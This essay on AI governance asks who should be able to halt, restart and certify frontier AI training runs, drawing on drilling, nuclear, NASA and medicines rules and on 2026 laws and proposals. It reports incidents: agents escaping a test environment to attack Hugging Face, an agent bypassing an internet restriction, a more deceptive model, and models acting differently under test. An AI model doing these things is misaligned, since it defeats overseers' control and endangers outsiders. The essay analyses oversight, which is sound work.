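Restart authority also matters more when runs are easy to resume. A manager can restart a paused run within minutes, before anyone understands what went wrong. The saved copy may also contain the problem. If a model learned to get around its restrictions on Tuesday and engineers saved it on Wednesday, the saved copy will get around them too. Whoever authorises the restart therefore has to decide which copy to use as well as when to begin.

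A bigger difficulty is that nobody watches most of the work. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success, AI agents can take far more actions than employees could read. The developer therefore has to rely on software, rather than a worker on site, to raise the alarm.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

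This puts the burden of proof where the Columbia board wanted it, because staff only have to show that they can't yet rule out danger, not that the run is dangerous. But the research team probably wants the run to finish, and the rule doesn't make clear what happens if the three teams disagree. OpenAI also estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company in a hurry may come to see that expense as waste, much as a utility might see a spare crew.

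AI developers' employees also have less personal reason to stop work. A rig worker who halts a dangerous job may save their own life, while an AI researcher who halts a run mostly protects strangers. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) compares this to pollution, where much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman said the company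 takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

Unlike the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, the two employees knew about the weakness. With the right to halt the tests, they could have made the executives order a restart instead of merely declining to act. They might still have hesitated to use that right, since it would have meant delaying their colleagues' launch to prevent an attack that hadn't happened yet.

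### The agent that got around a network restriction

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run didn't stop automatically as expected, causing confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI later paused all other training and tool-based use of its most capable models.

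The rules of four older industries would have divided the decisions differently.

| | Who would stop the run? | Who would decide on restart? | Who would have to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore drilling (US) | Anyone who saw the danger | The manager with ultimate work authority | The person in charge of the job, who must see that it stops |
| Nuclear power | The operators, once they passed a fixed limit (US) | The operator, with advice from its safety committee (Britain) | The regulator, within an hour (US), and again if the operator means to reject the committee's advice (Britain) |
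| NASA | The programme manager, unless the technical authority agreed to an exception | The programme manager, with that agreement or a superior's decision to overrule a refusal | Managers at the next level up |
| Medicines (EU) | The factory's managers | The managers, but a Qualified Person decides whether the product can leave | The Qualified Person, through the batch records |

Under the offshore rule, the reviewer could have stopped the run at once. But a question to a chatbot doesn't obviously risk the kinds of serious harm the rule covers. An AI developer would need a different trigger, such as any unauthorised contact with the internet, whether or not it does damage.

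The nuclear approach would have handled the confusion best. Operators who passed a safety limit had to shut the reactor down without first working out how much danger they were in. "No contact with the live internet" could be the same sort of limit, since it is easy to state and software can often detect when an agent crosses it.

NASA's procedure is better suited to the weeks after the stop. A programme manager who wanted to resume training before engineers had fixed the restriction would need the technical authority's agreement, and could appeal against a refusal. Appeals take far too long to rely on for stopping an agent that is already on the internet.

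A Qualified Person wouldn't have stopped the run either, but could have refused to certify the resulting model. OpenAI reached a similar result by deciding not to resume training the model, even though, by its own account, the scoring system was already penalising the behaviour correctly, so further training might have removed it. Abandoning the model was the safer choice because OpenAI couldn't test whether the behaviour remained as reliably as a chemist can measure whether an overheated tablet is still within its limits.

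Together, these rules suggest that a fixed limit should stop the run and that any reviewer should be able to enforce it. Someone who isn't responsible for finishing the run should decide whether to restart it, and an outsider should hear about the stop promptly. OpenAI published an account of the incident within a week, which is more than the offshore or medicines rules would have required.

Eight days after the incident, OpenAI set out guidelines for future runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. But in September a reviewer did acknowledge the alert, and the run carried on. If acknowledging an alert is enough to prevent the pause, the new rule wouldn't have paused that run. A run should pause unless someone has examined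 the alert and cleared it.

Developers should also regularly test the automatic stop. They can trigger a false alarm on a real run and resume it a few minutes later, whereas a drilling company can't cause a blowout to test its blowout preventer.

### Review by a committee

Britain's nuclear safety committees have independent members and the backing of a regulator. They also have time to deliberate, because reactors change slowly. But a training run can produce a noticeably different AI model between monthly meetings. AI Frontiers therefore considers nuclear power a poor source of methods for AI and prefers finance, where risks also change fast. It suggests naming an owner for each type of risk and having the owners meet regularly. This would suit AI, whose dangers range from malware to biological weapons, because no specialist understands all of them.

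A committee is too slow to monitor a training run, but it can review the plan beforehand and decide what would stop it. OpenAI's guidelines call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and the company would like these to become safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

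The guidelines reportedly also require another team member to write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to reply. This is a good idea. The rules of the Davis-Besse review boards didn't assign anyone to argue for a worse explanation of the boric acid. A person whose job is to disagree also needs less courage to do it. The dissent could become a formality, though, especially if its author hopes to work on the next run. A company could check for this by counting how many dissents have changed a plan.

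Independent members would be hard to find, because the people who can judge a new model's safety often work for a developer, used to work for one or might like to. OpenAI has brought in outsiders in another way. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four research organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) will get access to things like source code, monitoring systems and saved copies of models. That is probably much more than a committee member would see in meeting papers.

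However, Apollo will have only six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They could study a few questions thoroughly in that time, but they couldn't review every important run. They will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Publishing reports also makes them more like auditors than a safety authority.

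### Agreement before an exception

NASA's control over exceptions works only if somebody writes down the technical requirement and the person who rules on exceptions doesn't depend on the programme for pay or promotion.

AI developers can meet the first condition because, although they can't yet write a specification for a safe model, they can write rules for how to train one. For example, the rules can prohibit access to the live internet during training and require monitoring of every agent that uses tools. OpenAI already has similar rules. An engineer can often check within an hour whether a training run complies, and software can block one that doesn't. A developer can also test the barriers continually, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using the company's strongest models to look for ways out. Continual testing matters because an AI agent, unlike corrosion, may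 try one route after another until it finds a gap.

The second condition is harder to meet. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the senior leaders who review a safety case reportedly include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. This is real concurrence, much stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's right to advise on deployment. But some of these leaders are also responsible for producing the research.

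The head of safety may not be very independent of them either. In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The interim head of safety systems reported to her. To veto a run that Glaese wanted, the interim head would have to go against her own boss.

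OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld would agree, but they also want safety engineers to be independent of the project's managers. Safety staff could work alongside the research teams while someone outside those teams sets their pay and hears their appeals.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi suggests that the board and ordinary technical staff should also be able to block a run. That would avoid concentrating the power at one level of management. But Sagan's warning about redundancy applies, because a chief scientist who knows that five other people could also block a run may read the safety case less carefully.

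Exceptions also need an end date, or they will pile up as the shuttle's waivers did. An AI developer could make each exception expire when the run ends, or sooner if the model becomes much more powerful. Early expiry would cover cases like that of Boeing's software, which became much more powerful after the FAA had delegated the job of approving it.

### Certifying a model for release

A Qualified Person answers a narrow question, whether a batch of medicine meets approved limits, and has little to lose by refusing it. Someone deciding whether to release a new AI model has no approved limits to check against, a broader question to answer and more to lose by refusing.

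There is no agreed specification that a professional could certify against. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, but it will need time to write a specification.

Testing is also less conclusive for a model than for a tablet, which contains the same amount of NDMA whether or not a chemist is measuring it. Every copy of a finished model is identical, so in one respect a model is easier to test than 500,000 tablets. But the same copy can behave differently when it has new tools or a longer task, and it may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In its guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track this last problem, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make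 training AI models safer*.

Some dangers appear only once a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which the company gave to a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It then replayed some of the earlier cases with better monitoring, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones it still missed to be of low severity.

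A signature at public release would have come too late for that model, because staff were already using it. A developer therefore needs a separate approval before internal deployment. OpenAI's September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. In November, the company said a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these reviews, so it is unclear who has to agree.

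For now, a professional could certify only that the company tested the exact version it plans to release, that the required monitoring is running and that the right person approved every exception. This would be useful, but people might mistake it for a promise that the model is safe. A product can have complete paperwork and still be unsafe, as the contaminated valsartan tablets were.

A company can also compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more willing to exceed what users had authorised. Requiring each model to be no worse than the last is workable when nobody can agree on an absolute standard, but a more capable model can do more harm with the same faults.

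A person who refuses to sign off on an AI model would be under much more pressure than a pharmacist who refuses an overheated batch of tablets. Refusing a model costs far more, although some of the work might be saved, since OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model beneath GPT-6.1 Astra for further training. Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI has argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

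### A risk officer, auditors and a protected safety unit

AI developers could immediately give a risk officer direct access to the board, as banks do, at almost no cost. In Schuett's version of the three lines model, an AI company's chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, as American rules require at banks.

Schuett takes seriously the objections that extra layers cost money, slow decisions down and can blur responsibility. He also doubts that evidence from other industries fully applies to AI companies, because they concentrate on research and their products have a wider range of risks. He thinks how a company implements the model probably matters more than whether it adopts it.

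Schuett (2023) argues for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Besides reporting to the board, internal auditors would look for safety practices that don't work and give employees somewhere to take a concern. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring could have gone to such a team. Auditors might also have discovered before September that the automatic stop was unreliable, since testing controls is a normal part of their work.

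He accepts that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the results depend on the auditors' ability. The last problem is the most serious for AI, because an experienced auditor can check whether a company followed its procedure but may not know whether the procedure would detect a deceptive model. Pairing auditors with researchers from another part of the company would help, but it would take scarce specialists away from other safety work.

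A risk officer with access to the board may still be easy to replace. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) found this weakness in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as it was then set up. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, the membership rotated every year, and members had no protection from removal. The board also relied on the group for the information it needed to check the chief executive.

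Caputo models his remedy on American agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms and are hard to dismiss. He proposes protecting members of a developer's safety teams from removal, having the board ratify their appointments, and paying for their work from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth.

One objection is that a protected unit slows the company down and uses money that could have gone into beneficial products. Caputo also notes that American courts have increasingly rejected this kind of independence in government. He replies that the executive branch is at least meant to serve the public, whereas a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good. His reply is fair, and slowing the company down is partly the purpose of a protected unit.

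A more awkward objection is that a safety unit that answers to the board could lose its protection if the directors who support it leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within days, and most of those directors soon left.

A separate fund also doesn't remove the incentive created by owning shares. Suppose a risk officer owns $5 million of the company's stock, and blocking a release would cut the price by 3%, costing the officer $150,000. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that makes the shares worthless, approving it costs the officer an expected $5,000. The officer is financially better off approving the release, even if the disaster would harm outsiders far more than shareholders.

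The company could pay its safety officials entirely in cash. That would remove most of the conflict of interest, but it could make the job much less attractive than a research post at the same company. Because so few qualified people are available, the salary would have to be high enough to make up for the missing shares, and the board would have to set it.

### An executive who answers for safety

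Senior executives at AI developers, like aviation's accountable executive, control the money that safety requires. They can pay for more monitoring or give a safety team more computers, which a risk officer usually can't do.

It is less clear who is responsible for security at OpenAI. Employees told the New York Times that many day-to-day security decisions fall to the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, and that chief executive Sam Altman isn't closely involved. Brockman also took over the ChatGPT business in 2026, PYMNTS reports, so he has the same conflict of interest as an airline's accountable executive.

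OpenAI's guidelines make the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and they make safety part of performance reviews. This is sensible as long as the leader can spend money on safeguards and delay the run. Otherwise the company is holding someone responsible for accidents they don't have the means to prevent. Performance reviews also mean that safety is judged by colleagues who want the next model, unless the law gives a regulator a say.

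David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks new rules won't be enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he blames the culture of rushing from launch to launch, and wants AI companies to have the overlapping safeguards of nuclear plants and busy airports. He may well be right about the culture, but managers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant put production first even though the plant had two review boards.

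A developer can at least record its executives' decisions. OpenAI's guidelines call for records of AI agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards, and a developer could keep the same kind of record for its executives. Anyone who restarts a run or rejects a dissent would have to enter a reason under their own name before the software lets the work continue.

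## What can law add that a company cannot secure by its own rules?

Law can stop a company from revoking a safety power when it becomes inconvenient, and it can bind competitors to the same rule. A company can't do either by itself. But the American laws and agreements described below mostly require AI developers to publish plans, report incidents and admit auditors. None protects a particular person's power to block a model. Europe's code of practice comes closest, because it calls for a senior risk executive who doesn't also run research, though it doesn't give that executive a veto.

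### A promise the company can take back

Suppose an AI developer's board appoints a safety officer and lets her veto the internal deployment of any model. A year later she blocks one, just as a rival announces a better model. The chief executive persuades the board to amend the policy, and staff are using the blocked model by the evening. If the company dismisses the officer, her contract may entitle her to compensation, but it doesn't stop the company from using the model.

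The board could write the veto into the company's charter, or require a separate trust to agree to any change. Either measure would make a reversal slower and more visible. But the people who agreed to the restriction can usually agree to remove it, and the public it protects usually has no right to enforce it.

Competition makes the promise harder to keep. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If an officer blocks a model for six weeks, her company could therefore lose much of its lead. A law that made every developer wait in the same circumstances would greatly reduce that loss. Developers abroad could still carry on, so one country's law solves only part of the problem.

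### Six ways to protect a safety officer

The law could require a regulator to approve the officer's appointment, as Britain does for chief risk officers at large banks. The regulator would check that she understands how to test models and isn't also in charge of research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier AI labs at roughly five, so officials could interview every candidate. A deadline for the decision and an approved deputy would keep the post from sitting empty if approval is slow.

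The law could also require the company to notify the regulator before dismissing or overruling its safety official, much as British nuclear operators must when they intend to reject their safety committee's advice. But a developer can restart a paused training run in minutes, so a notice sent "as soon as practicable" might arrive too late. A better rule would make the company wait, perhaps three days, after sending the notice before it goes ahead. The rule should also apply if a manager asks a more lenient official to approve something she has refused.

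A legal ban on interfering with a safety officer would cover threats, pay cuts and less obvious tactics, such as denying her the computers she needs to test a model. American aviation law has had a ban on interference since 2020, but the FAA's 2025 allegation against Boeing suggests that a ban alone may not be enough. The law could make retaliation easier to prove by presuming that any dismissal within a year of an officer's refusal to approve a model is retaliation, unless the company shows otherwise.

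If the officer stops a run that uses $2 million of computing a day, and engineers take ten days to establish that nothing was wrong, the stop costs the company $20 million. Norwegian safety representatives aren't liable for such losses, and an AI law could similarly protect anyone who stops a run in good faith. It could also protect directors who support the stop. Anthropic became publicly traded in November 2026, and public shareholders might sue over an expensive delay.

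Personal liability addresses the opposite mistake, approving a dangerous model. It would also give the officer a strong answer to an impatient chief executive, as it does for Qualified Persons. A chief executive who overrides her should become liable for the decision instead.

Finally, the law could make having the officer a condition of the company's licence, as the EU does with Qualified Persons. While the post is vacant, an AI developer could be required to suspend new training runs and internal deployments but allowed to keep its existing products online for customers who depend on them. A regulator would probably find this penalty easier to use than closing the company, given that the NRC hesitated to shut down even one reactor at Davis-Besse.

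Requiring notice and then a short wait is probably the best value of the six. Pausing the run above for three days would cost $6 million, and officials wouldn't have to certify that the model was safe. The chief executive could still override the officer but couldn't keep the decision private.

### What today's rules require inside a company

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code, published in July 2025, largely follows the three lines model. Under it, a company is presumed to have divided responsibility properly if, among other things, a board committee oversees the risks and a senior executive monitors them. That executive can't also be responsible for core business such as research or product development.

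This is close to what Appendix B means by independence from cost and schedule. But the code doesn't give the executive the power to block a model, and it doesn't require a regulator to approve the executive's dismissal. A company might try to comply by appointing someone with no influence, but that would be risky because, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out, the code's commitments are to be interpreted according to their purpose.

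California's SB 53 leaves more to the company. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state's lawmakers, describes the law's requirements as largely about public reporting. Each year, large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their governance structures. According to a California Legislature summary, developers must also report on the risks of using their models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties.

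SB 53 can give an officer's veto some legal force, because it penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. If the framework contains the veto and the chief executive ignores it, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. But the company can change the framework first, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in documents separate from the policy that creates its Responsible Scaling Officer, so SB 53 may not protect that officer's powers.

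The whistleblower rules in SB 53 cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that fits a safety officer. They protect her if she warns her superiors or the authorities about a serious danger, but don't expressly protect her for refusing to approve a model. She would therefore be wise to put her reasons for refusing in writing.

California's 2026 auditing laws concern assessors from outside the company. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). An auditor's findings could give a company's safety officer evidence that management can't easily dismiss. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January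 2027, is mainly about disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks for more internal oversight at companies, but it isn't a law. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise to "empower an internal team" to make sure that safety controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor would also assess the controls, and an independent board committee would receive reports from the team and the auditor.

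In December the companies agreed to form their teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

If the companies keep these promises, their safety teams will gain the access to directors that bank risk officers gained after 2008. But the quoted terms don't specify whether an "empowered" team can stop a training run, or who can dismiss its head. A company could meet every deadline with a team that only gives advice. The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so the companies' results may be hard to compare.

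| | Legal force | Safety role inside the company | Protection for a power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Senior risk executive, separate from research | None specified |
| SB 53 (California) | Binding | Whatever the company's framework describes | Penalty for ignoring the framework, until the company changes it |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Binding | None; they concern outside assessors | None |
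| RAISE Act (New York) | Binding from January 2027 | Left to the company | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal team and board committee | None specified |

### The proposals of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that a state agency had prepared with four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

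A shutdown order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state would therefore control the restart, as Norway's inspectorate does when a safety representative halts work.

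Most of a safety officer's objections would fall well short of that threshold. Strange behavior in one test may deserve a week's investigation, but it isn't compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The company would still need someone inside who could order a smaller stop.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several recommendations that would help the person who holds safety authority. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and demonstrate that they can shut down their models.

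The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies in order to keep getting work. State assignment would reduce that pressure. A similar problem arose when Boeing chose the employees who acted for the FAA. The recommendations in the governor's announcement all still need legislation, and none covers who may appoint or dismiss a company's own safety officer.

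On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier". According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the last principle would let the authorities block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the new rules.

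Amodei wants Congress to limit recursive self-improvement by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Competition is probably one reason its wait is shorter. The company can also shorten that wait further whenever it likes.

A compulsory wait would help a safety officer in much the same way as a nuclear hold point. She would get time to study the model without having to object first, and colleagues couldn't blame her for the delay. But she would still need the power to refuse at the end of the wait.

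Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in how the country deals with AI, including in controls on internal deployment, a power to stop and protection for whistleblowers.

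### An industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted something similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). The new body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). It would set benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments and help developers test models before release. The companies hadn't decided whether it should also assess models itself.

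This body could usefully define an "empowered" safety team, for example by requiring that the team's head have direct access to the board and the power to pause a run. Enforcing such a requirement would be harder. American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which a government agency oversees. The AI body, by contrast, is expected to operate independently of government, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

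In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about voluntary bodies. They studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that groups of companies working together had been key to improving safety in both. They think such groups could also use their members' expertise to reduce the risks of frontier AI without overburdening those companies.

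But airlines and nuclear operators also had powerful regulators. An American nuclear company that ignored INPO, its industry's safety organisation, would still need a licence from the NRC. Simpson and colleagues address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, which suggests that they don't expect industry bodies to manage alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the government should approve any private assessors and keep the authority to act if the assessors fail.

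### Objections to new laws

A rule about who can dismiss a safety officer doesn't depend on how the next model works. The objection that nobody knows enough about AI to write good rules yet is therefore much weaker against legal protections for her than against technical requirements. If a law specifies a particular test, developers may have to keep running it long after better ones exist. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) distinguish specific rules like this from broad principles, such as requiring AI systems to be safe and secure. They recommend starting with principles under close supervision and probably adding more rules later.

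Established companies might also shape the rules to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made this criticism of Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complained that Amodei ignored the need to control the officials who would hold the kill switch. Exempting small developers would help protect competition, although a growing company might still struggle when it reached the threshold. Court review and published decisions would help keep officials in check. A regulator could, for instance, publish each override notice after a year, with commercial secrets removed.

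A named officer is also a convenient scapegoat. After an accident, the chief executive could point to her signature, even if the company had refused her the staff to test the model properly. Heavy personal liability might drive good candidates away or lead the officer to refuse almost everything. British banking law limits this danger by making liability depend on whether a manager took reasonable steps. An AI law could do the same and require the company to keep a record of every request the officer made for staff, time or computers.

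Legal protection may achieve little if the regulator is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology found this problem in a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would test models before release. The agency would have no power to block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt the agency has enough expertise or money to examine the most complex models.

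A safety officer inside the company can make up for some of this, because she sees the model every day and can tell officials where to look. But a three-day wait might expire before a busy agency read her objections. The law could instead make the company wait for the agency's answer, but only when its own officer has refused. If five developers each had four such disputes a year, the agency would have 20 cases to decide.
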